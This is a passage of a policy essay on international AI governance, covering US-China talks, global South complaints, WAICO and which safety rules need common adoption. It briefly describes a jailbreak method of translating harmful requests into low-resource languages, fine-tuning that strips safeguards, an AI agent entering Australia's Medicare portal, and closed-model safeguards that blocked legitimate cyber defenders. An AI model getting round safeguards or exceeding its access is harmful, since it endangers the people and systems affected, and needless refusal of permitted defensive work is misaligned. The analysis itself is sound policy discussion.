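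Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he renamed "super intelligence". Shortly before, the Secretary-General had warned the Assembly about AI agents "going rogue". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely.

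Trump also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. He claimed that the people who now said AI would kill everyone had once said global warming would do so within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, pointed out that the 2018 UN report Trump had in mind put the world about 12 years from long-term warming of 1.5 degrees and did not predict that everyone would die.

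The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and that America wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits, Borenstein and Peltz reported. He argued that countries should make their own arrangements for understanding and using the technology, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

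These speeches combine a claim about who should decide with a claim that others exaggerate the danger. The comparison with climate change supports only the second claim. If the danger were negligible, even someone who thought America owed safety to the whole world would ask little of the American government. If the danger is serious, putting Americans first gives the government a strong reason to act, because Americans would be among those killed.

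The administration has acted at home. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which "went dark worldwide" for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Foreign users also lost access, without any say in the decision. By October the administration had an accord with six developers and a task force to carry it out. The director of national intelligence might let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

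Many governments put their own citizens first, but few draw Trump's conclusion from it. In the 2025 debate, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, argued that protecting citizens required investment in defensive AI, and in the same speech called for new international mechanisms. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wanted countries to compete for national interest while cooperating for humankind. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

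### How far self-interest goes

A government that cared only about its own citizens might still spend a great deal to prevent an AI catastrophe, and a rough cost-benefit calculation shows how much.

Regulators routinely put a money value on reducing the risk of death, based on what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety. At $10 million per life, somewhat below the figures that American agencies now use, an average American would pay about $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. If a catastrophe would kill everyone and a safeguard would remove the risk completely, the value of the safeguard is the risk, multiplied by the number of people alive now, multiplied by $10 million. The number of people is taken to be 340 million for the United States and 8.2 billion for the world.

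A 1 percent risk means 3.4 million expected American deaths, a loss valued at $34 trillion, or about what the American economy produces in a year. The table compares this with smaller risks and shows whether a $100 billion safeguard would be worth buying.

| Risk that the safeguard removes | Value in American lives | Value in all lives | Worth $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion | $820 trillion | Yes, for Americans alone |
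| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $8.2 trillion | Yes, for Americans alone |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $820 billion | Only if foreigners count |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.4 billion | $82 billion | No |

If only American lives count, the safeguard is worth its price when the risk is above roughly 1 in 34,000. If everyone's life counts equally, it is worth buying at any risk above about 1 in 820,000. Between those two figures, the decision depends on whether the American government gives weight to foreigners' lives.

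The safeguard would still pass if some of the assumptions were less generous. The $34 trillion estimate is more than Americans would actually pay, because nobody can pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk as easily as $100 to remove a tiny one. But the safeguard would pass even if the true value were a hundredth of that. Valuing foreign lives at an American price is also open to objection. At $1 million for each foreigner, removing a 1-in-100,000 risk would be worth about $113 billion, and the safeguard would only just pass.

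The assumption that everyone dies matters much more. If an AI-assisted epidemic had a 1 percent chance of killing 10 million people, most of them in countries with weak hospitals and 100,000 of them Americans, preventing it would be worth $10 billion counting only American lives and $1 trillion counting all lives. A government that counted only Americans would turn down the $100 billion safeguard even though the risk was high. National self-interest is a good guide when a catastrophe would strike everyone alike, but it can fail badly when most of the victims would be in other countries.

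Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made a related argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They applied standard cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks, counting the benefits to Americans alive today, and concluded that the United States should spend far more on prevention than it does. They contrasted this approach with longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. They argued that present voters would refuse the sacrifices needed to give full weight to all future generations, whereas democracies accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it already supports a lot of prevention.

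Shulman and Thornley's conclusion depends on fairly high estimates of risk. They drew on the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 1 in 10. If the risk is anywhere near that, the benefits to current citizens are enough to justify a large safety budget. If it is thousands of times smaller, the case for that budget can depend on counting the benefits to foreigners. Their argument also lets critics of present policy reply to the White House that a government that really put Americans first would be doing more.

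### Whether talk of national security causes races

The most serious objection to the view is that if every government treats AI as a matter of national survival, each may hurry to get ahead, and all of them may end up less safe. Russia's representative made a similar point in the 2025 debate, warning that a race to outpace rivals without matching work on safety could, like the arms race, endanger humanity's future.

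Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral dissertation examined historical evidence on why states fail to deal with threats to humanity. It covered ten cases, some in much more detail than others. Four concerned nuclear weapons: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the spread of the weapons, nuclear winter and the later campaign to ban them. The others were biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. In each case, someone with standing to speak had presented the danger as a threat to all of humanity. Sears counted a case as a failure if states then did too little to remove the danger.

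He found that in the failures, the great powers did not agree that the threat to humanity came first, and concern for national survival prevailed. Atomic energy is the classic example. In 1946 the United States proposed to the UN that an international authority control dangerous atomic work everywhere. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other enough to give way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

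Sears studied successes as well as failures. Action on biological weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole and the spread of nuclear weapons all succeeded at least in part. But he studied only dangers for which someone had already appealed to humanity, so his cases provide little evidence about dangers that governments handled quietly as national problems. Several of the ten cases also involve the same two rivals and the same weapons, so they amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

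In 2024, Gideon Futerman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, used Sears's findings to criticize Aschenbrenner. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity", and complained that the essays treated China, more than AI itself, as the existential threat. He argued that such writing helps cause the race it predicts, makes a pause or a joint international project look like surrender, and shifts decisions to security officials who may push safety researchers aside.

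Futerman also doubted that a country would use its lead to be careful. Two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons give his view some support. Many of the scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb did so because they feared a German one. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close to having a bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else carried on. In the late 1950s, American politicians campaigned on the claim that the United States was on the wrong side of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, when it was actually ahead.

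Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that rivalry caused both the talk and the failures. Leaders who fear each other will speak of national survival and refuse to disarm, so persuading them to speak differently might change nothing. Sears's cases do not rule this out. Rivalry does not always prevent agreement, since the superpowers were still rivals when they agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and a ban on biological weapons in 1972, but tension had eased by then and neither treaty required them to give up much. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons. The United States had already given up biological weapons when it agreed to the ban, and the Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly expanded its programme.

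The 1987 ozone agreement fits Futerman's argument even less well. American officials had calculated that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals would benefit Americans far more than it cost them. The appeal to humanity may have helped, but a government that cared only about Americans would also have signed. Futerman admitted that appealing to humanity was the harder approach and might not work. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause with little argument.

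How much the talk matters probably depends on what each side wants. If the United States and China would each race even when certain that the other had stopped, kinder words would achieve little. But if both would prefer to hold back together, and each races only because it fears being left behind, the outcome depends on trust. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In this situation, an official who describes the other side as bent on domination can cause a race that neither side wanted. The more each government fears the technology itself, the closer the two come to an assurance game, since winning is worth little to a country that cannot control what it has built.

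### Talks between the United States and China

Dealings between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 offer a modest test of this view, because the American side openly put its national interest first. Fear of catastrophe had already put AI at the top of the agenda before Xi visited Washington in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Garekar reported that leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but that Trump saw AI as a contest with China and refused.

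Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York that week. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials from both had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Meanwhile, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

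A channel for reporting AI incidents makes sense even for governments that accept no duty to each other's people. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American power company, officials in Washington might have only hours to decide whether China had attacked them. A prompt message from Beijing could prevent a reprisal. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and in 1971 they agreed to warn each other about accidents with nuclear weapons that might lead to war.

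But such a channel does not make the accident less likely. Roytburg noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the Security Council for more than a channel: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to check one another's compliance, then a worldwide alert system. China also wanted other things from Washington, including looser American controls on chip exports, so its interest in talking did not necessarily reflect worry about safety.

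Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account repeated the line about human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Joe Biden stated in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

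These talks count against the strongest version of Futerman's worry, because a government that describes AI as a race it must win still met with its rival and proposed something useful. The talks are also consistent with a milder version, in which such governments will share warnings but will not slow down. By early December neither government had announced a limit on what its companies may build, and a few months of diplomacy is too short a time to show whether either will.

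The talks also show that when each state bargains for its own citizens, countries with little to offer get less protection. China can offer the United States something in return for a warning, but most countries have much less to offer. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have given Australia an earlier warning about the agent in its health portal. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify any country that its nuclear accident might affect. The United States and China have not announced any comparable requirement for AI.

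## The view that poorer countries should not pay for risks others create

Countries with little to offer Washington or Beijing can still object to how others try to make AI safe. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Many governments and scholars in the global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, share these complaints.

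They make three claims, often in the same speech: that safety research misses some harms, that rules made in the name of safety can keep technology from countries that came to it late, and that people who did not create a danger should not bear its cost. These claims can lead to different policies. Someone who thinks safety tests miss harms in Africa should want more testing, while someone who fears losing access to technology will usually want fewer restrictions. The claim about cost is compatible with either strict or loose rules, as long as the people who created the danger pay for them.

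### Harms that safety tests miss

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when a system leaves the laboratory and interacts with particular institutions and people. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, accepts that model risks deserve serious attention but objects that most international safety work covers only those risks.

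She gives four examples of what it misses: credit-scoring systems that exclude informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens have no real way to refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested it in. The UN's scientific panel had found a case of the last kind, in which machines translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model can pass every frontier safety test and still make that mistake, because the tests seldom include the affected languages.

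Orembo also argues that common safety measures depend on institutions that many countries lack. A transparency report is useful where journalists read it, regulators can demand changes and courts can award damages. Where these institutions are missing, a company can publish the same report without consequences.

Costa Rica's science minister said in Geneva that the safety agenda has developed this way because concentrated AI infrastructure produces concentrated evidence about risk. Government safety institutes test frontier models under voluntary arrangements with the companies, and few countries in the global South have such an institute. Kenya belongs to the international network of these institutes but still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems. Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build its own institute, so she proposes one under the African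 Union. It would pool scarce experts and draw on civil society groups, which often see harms before officials do.

Orembo describes kinds of harm without counting cases, so her article does not show how common they are. None of her examples is a catastrophe in the sense of mass death, although she calls such harms existential for the people affected. One could reply that credit and welfare need their own good regulators, and that an institute set up to prevent catastrophes should keep to that work.

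That reply is reasonable for credit scoring but weaker for language. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave usable help with 79% of them when an attacker could try several languages, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the UN panel still found in 2026 that safeguards work less well in such languages. Someone planning an attack can use whichever language works, so testing models in African languages would help protect people everywhere.

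### Safety rules and access to technology

Pakistan made the claim about access at the Security Council in September 2026, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reported. Pakistan also acknowledged the danger, and its foreign minister said that the top priority was to keep human judgment and control over AI.

Similar worries arose over nuclear technology. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries jointly tightened their export rules in response, and many developing countries saw this as powerful countries keeping a useful technology to themselves. Both sides had a point, since the reactor had helped India build a bomb, but most of the countries that wanted nuclear power did not want bombs.

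Chip export controls are the main case in dispute today. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it also began requiring licences for sales to more than 40 other countries, including Pakistan, partly to stop chips from reaching China indirectly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped purchases by most countries, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is less advanced than its best chips, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

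In 2026, the United States relaxed its chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates supported it in the conflict with Iran, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. But PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* described American controls on chips and model weights as intensifying, and reported that China sees them as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. The chip controls were still in force in September, when Xi made loosening them one of his main requests in Washington.

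These controls support Pakistan's complaint only in part. American officials have mostly defended them as a way to hold back China's military, not to prevent an accident, and the present administration plays down existential risk. Still, a licence to buy chips depends largely on the buyer's location and that country's relations with the United States. A Pakistani laboratory would do little to improve its chances by inviting foreign inspectors in. These criteria would be poorly suited to a policy meant to make AI safe for everyone.

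Chip controls could help reduce catastrophic risk because they are one of the few ways to limit who trains very capable models. Officials can count chips, but nobody can recall software once it has spread. But the same chips can train a model to recognise crop disease or to break into a bank.

For most poor countries, however, price is a bigger obstacle than licences. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and open weights, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). But storing that many parameters at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 20 H200 chips, which would cost around $600,000, excluding electricity. Few African universities could afford that even without export controls.

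The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for Pakistan's worry. Clément Delangue told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend the company, but the models' safeguards blocked them. The team used an open Chinese model instead. The safeguards evidently could not distinguish repelling an attack from planning one. Developers can reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders special access, as they did when they first released their strongest models to selected organisations, but a hospital network in Togo would probably wait a long time for such access.

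China may also restrict access. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said it was unclear whether the motive was safety or fear of losing know-how. Either way, countries that chose Chinese models because American ones were closed could lose access to those too.

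### China's call for governance through the UN

China has pressed the claim about access more forcefully than any other large power. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 24 November that governments must protect every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes. He warned against technological barriers and "overstretching the concept of national security", and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xi Jinping made much the same case in a speech in Shanghai in July, and also said that countries should oppose placing one country's security above that of others, according to China Daily's *Full text* (Xi, 2026).

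The proposal is attractive to small states because Malawi has as many votes as the United States in the General Assembly. But the Security Council could not bind Chinese companies against China's will, because China has a veto there.

Some critics object to the UN governance that China prefers. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, wrote in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that China favours forums where only governments make decisions, rather than ones that include companies and civil society. In his view, China's idea of sovereignty over the internet amounts in practice to state control of information. Orembo wants civil society to help identify harms, so her programme differs from China's on this point, even though she and China both speak for the global South.

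### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China gave this position its own institution on 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, ten of the countries are in Africa and 12 in Asia, including South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan. The others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia, but no major Western democracy.

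Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo, signed on 30 and 31 July. By November there were 38 founding members. Xinhua reported that China became the first to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, and that its foreign ministry said on 9 November that it would push ahead with getting the organisation running.

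According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to guide AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states.

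The promises made to developing countries so far come from China itself. Xi announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and access for 30 countries to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. A timely flood warning could save many lives. The training is more modest than it sounds, because 5,000 places spread evenly over the 130 or so countries of the global South come to about eight per country per year.

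WAICO's announced aims mention safety without naming any catastrophic risk or setting any limit on frontier AI. Xi's speech was more specific, calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati noted that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she cautioned that "control" has had several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, and that Xi's words did not clearly show concern about misaligned AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, thought the change in tone was meaningful and linked it to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier. She added that China still imposed only modest requirements on the models themselves.

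Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak institute CEIAS, observed that WAICO treats safety largely as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. Wider access can prevent harm, such as by letting a hospital repair its own software, but it cannot prevent a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco from losing control of an AI system. Blablová also pointed to studies that found the safeguards of some leading Chinese models easier to bypass than those of comparable Western models. She suggested that WAICO could make AI safer in all the countries that use Chinese models if it promoted rigorous testing along with the models.

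### Chinese influence

Many outside observers suspect that WAICO is mainly a way to spread Chinese technology and influence. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, compared it with earlier institutions that China founded and led, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service expressed the same suspicion in *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, though Ukraine is at war with one of WAICO's founding members. Caster described how an organisation that trains officials and sets technical standards might gradually shape what everyone accepts as good practice without replacing any existing body.

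Shinan Hao, a Chinese scholar at Shanghai International Studies University, partly agrees. He said in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* that AI cooperation could become a new phase of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. He thought it could give Chinese companies an early advantage in new markets.

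Xue Lan of Tsinghua University rejected the suspicion in the same article. He said that China's concern about the digital divide was genuine, that the training could do good, and that the idea of using it to impose Chinese values was "a really far-fetched fantasy". He added that China would welcome American help with the training. Hao answered more practically, saying that Southeast Asian countries gain when two powers compete for them and lose if they have to rely on one.

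Hao's answer is the more persuasive because it does not depend on China's motives. China can want customers and still offer a good deal. The United States has its own offer in Pax Silica, a group built around secure supplies of chips and minerals, and India and the Philippines belong to it. The important question for a WAICO member is whether it could leave. Open weights make leaving easier, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a dispute. By contrast, foreign users of two Anthropic models lost access in June when the US government intervened. Data centres, technical standards and trained staff are harder to replace than a model.

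For catastrophic risk, how WAICO's members will vote matters more. Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. That group could help get strict limits on frontier AI adopted if China backed them, or help block them if China decided they were a Western trick.

### Who bears the cost

The claim about cost rests on the familiar principle that people who take a risk for profit should pay to make it safe and pay for the damage if they fail. Frontier AI can impose costs on outsiders even when no disaster occurs. Australia, for example, had to clean up after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. The same work would take a far larger share of Togo's budget.

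*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that richer countries are building highly capable AI but its effects will fall disproportionately on poorer ones. Cheap labour has long been these poorer countries' main advantage in world trade. If AI can do the work of a call centre in Manila or a garment factory in Dhaka, companies may bring the work home and automate it, and the profits will go mostly to the countries that own the AI.

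They also point to Myanmar, where less than 1% of people had internet access in 2011 and about 44% did by 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn a living, but some used the new platforms to spread hatred, which made ethnic violence worse. Facebook, the main platform, admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent this harm, which fell on people in Myanmar while the company collected the revenue.

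A defender of the companies could point out that poor countries also receive benefits they did not pay for, such as free models and medical discoveries. These benefits may reduce what the companies owe, but hardly eliminate it, because the people who benefit may not be the people who suffer, and nobody asked either group whether it accepted the exchange.

The principle identifies who should pay, but that may not be who has to act. Kenyans have to update the servers in a Kenyan hospital, even if Americans ought to pay for the work. Climate law deals with a similar problem through common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but owe different amounts.

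By this reasoning, China should be among those who pay, because it produces more notable AI models than any country except the United States. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, wrote that China's insistence that it is part of the developing world looks increasingly strained. China can speak for poorer countries much more easily on access to technology than on who should pay for the risks.

### A challenge from within the global South

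Even if poor countries should not pay for frontier AI, they may still need to concern themselves with it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that they do. Besides lost income, the researchers expected highly capable AI to make wars deadlier, help repressive governments stay in power, make people easier to manipulate and push weaker cultures further aside. They also warned that AI with misaligned goals could cause great loss of life, possibly even human extinction. They argued that general concern about AI would not be enough, and that everyone who cares about people in these countries should try to influence how companies develop the most capable systems.

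Their argument makes Orembo's division between model risks and deployment risks look less sharp. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020. A model that can plan attacks is more dangerous where armed groups are already fighting and the police are weak, so the harm depends on what the model can do and where people use it.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that some poorer countries have influence they can use through four channels. Events since then have affected these channels very differently.

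Data centres were one possible source of influence. If companies trained highly capable models on computers in, say, India or Brazil, those governments could set safety conditions. So far little of this has happened. Most of the computing power is still in the United States and China, and a host that needs American chips also has to stay on good terms with the US government. India and Singapore, two of the countries that the 2023 paper described as most influential, have both joined Pax Silica. A host that imposed strict conditions alone might also lose the project to a neighbour.

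Another channel was human feedback. Companies improve a model by paying people to compare its answers, then training it to produce the kind those people prefer. Much of this work went to countries such as Kenya, and a government could in principle forbid firms on its territory to do the work for reckless developers. This channel has narrowed because developers now get much of their feedback from other AI models and from automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works.

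The paper's point about open models has held up best. Developers anywhere can fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further for a particular purpose) and remove its safeguards in the process. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, and by August Kimi K3 ranked among the top three models on one index. Governments outside the United States and China therefore have something to regulate, but this also weakens their claim that they played no part in creating the danger. If someone in Lagos turned an open model into a weapon, the Nigerian government would be best placed to stop it, and people in Ghana could fairly ask why it had not.

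The last channel was international rule-making, where Abungu, Malonza and Adan relied on historical examples. Developing countries had argued that public health mattered more than patents, and in 2001 they won a World Trade Organization declaration confirming governments' right to override patents on medicines. In climate talks, some developing countries had argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth. Abungu, Malonza and Adan asked what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development.

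In 2026, Pakistan warned against denial of technology, and 38 countries joined an organisation that offers access and training. The 2023 paper was right that these countries could matter, but so far they have used their influence mainly to get more AI, and much less to make the most capable systems safer. They may have good reason to want AI soon, but that doesn't settle whether safety rules would delay it much. They also have little evidence of their own about frontier models, so a delegate from Nairobi demanding stricter limits would have to rely on tests run by the companies and governments she was trying to bind.

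## Which rules must be common and which can be left to each country

Pakistan wants access to AI, France wants limits on the most dangerous systems, and the United States wants no global authority over AI. All three could in principle accept a common minimum, a short list of safety rules that apply in every country. Supporters of this middle position would let each country decide the rest, including what chatbots may say and how quickly employers may automate.

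Governments already treat smallpox this way. After vaccination had eliminated the disease, they agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, because a leak from any laboratory could spread it worldwide again. In 1978, a photographer at the medical school in Birmingham, England, had died of smallpox that probably escaped from a laboratory in her building. But each country still decides which vaccines schoolchildren must have.

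The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists arguments for and against coordinating AI rules internationally. Without coordination, countries struggle to deal with harm that starts abroad, and companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest. But coordination limits sovereignty, takes years to negotiate, and makes it harder to try different rules or adapt them to a country's culture and economy. Supporters of a common minimum need a way to decide which matters justify these drawbacks.

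### The test and five cases

Their test is whether lax regulation in one country would endanger people in others. Taken literally, this would cover far too much, since almost anything a large country does hurts somebody abroad. The test is more useful if it also requires that the harm be catastrophic and that other countries be unable to prevent it with their own rules.

A model that helps make biological weapons meets all of these conditions. If one country let a company sell such a model without safeguards, a customer in a second country could use it to start an epidemic that spread to a third, even if the third had banned the model. Governments are also closest to agreement on this risk. Nearly all of them have joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, and Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification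 system (Fluegel 2025).

Publishing a dangerous model's weights also calls for a common rule, since nobody can recall the copies. A ban in the United States would protect Americans very little if China allowed the release. This does not justify banning all open models, since letting a company publish a small translation model endangers nobody.

Speech rules for chatbots can mostly be left to each country. Germany bans Holocaust denial and Thailand punishes insults to its king, while American law protects both kinds of speech. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* reports that Singapore has a new law placing duties on services that host harmful AI-generated images. Each country can apply its rules to the companies that serve its residents, so it does not need the others to adopt them. Enforcement will be imperfect, but if someone in Thailand gets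 a forbidden joke from a foreign chatbot, that does not put people in other countries at risk.

Job protection is less simple. If the Philippines required call centres to keep human staff while India let them automate, Filipinos could lose work because India's rules were looser. The harm would be serious but not catastrophic in the sense of mass death, and the Philippine government could respond with retraining or wage insurance. Countries also have different needs. Japan, which is short of workers, may welcome automation that a country with millions of unemployed young people would resist.

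Training models on local languages and values seems the easiest matter to leave to each country. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) compared a model's answers with opinion surveys from many countries and found that, by default, the answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. If Kenya had a model trained to answer questions about family life as most Kenyans would, those answers would not threaten anyone else. But Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data are harmless. Kenya could therefore choose the language and values freely, but the developer should afterwards test again whether the model can help someone make biological weapons.

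### Where the test gives no clear answer

The answer on jobs could change if the losses were large enough. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that employment crises can spread between countries as other economic crises do. If AI put a third of Americans out of work within two years, demand for Mexican and Vietnamese exports would collapse, and neither government could do much about it. Amodei wanted countries to coordinate their economic support, which is much less than a common rule on layoffs.

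The test also does not settle how much danger is too much. A model that explains laboratory methods to a biology student makes an attack slightly more likely, but so does a textbook. The Canadian think tank CIGI proposed three levels in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*: no international rules for low-risk AI, common standards for riskier AI, and a ban on developing AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures exist. Governments might find three levels easier to negotiate than one, though they would still have to agree on which level each model belongs in.

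Cybersecurity may be the hardest area to classify, because attackers and defenders use the same models. A common rule that withheld these models from everyone could leave hospitals less protected. How fast hospitals can fix security flaws also varies by country.

Some people doubt that countries could even agree on which AI risks to worry about. A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that governments define AI risk to suit themselves. In the scholar's view, American talk of frontier models makes American companies essential partners in controlling them, European talk of trustworthy AI builds on Europe's experience of regulating data, and China's description of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. The scholar thought a unified framework was neither achievable nor necessary, and wanted countries to try competing ways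 of governing AI.

The advice to let countries experiment with their own rules is good for hiring software, because a government can see that a rule has failed and change it. It is much worse for engineered pathogens, because a failed experiment in one country could kill people in countries with stricter rules. The scholar may be right about governments' motives, but governments with selfish motives can still fear the same epidemic.

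### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei of Anthropic offered the Security Council a plan in September that starts with whatever is hardest to oppose. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*, he considered misuse and loss of control too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries alone. Xinhua described the steps:

1. Countries make narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
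2. They build systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying one another's commitments.
3. They adopt common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and notify one another of AI incidents that matter to global security.

This order makes political sense because governments that have already renounced biological weapons would give up almost nothing by banning AI help with them, and the talks would produce shared definitions and working contacts. But the first step is mostly symbolic until the second is in place. The 1972 convention has no inspection system, which helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons programme.

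Verifying a promise about AI might be easier than finding a secret weapons laboratory. Inspectors could ask a Chinese model and an American model the same questions and compare the answers. But a company could show inspectors one version of its model and run another. The questions are also sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon reveals a lot about how to make one.

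The United States and China have begun near the end of Amodei's list, with the American proposal to exchange warnings about incidents. This is understandable, because a warning after an accident doesn't require either side to open its laboratories. But the two governments could stop there and still say they were cooperating.

Amodei had proposed a less inclusive arrangement in June, a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block any model that failed. He hoped other countries would gradually meet the coalition's standards and the whole world would eventually join.

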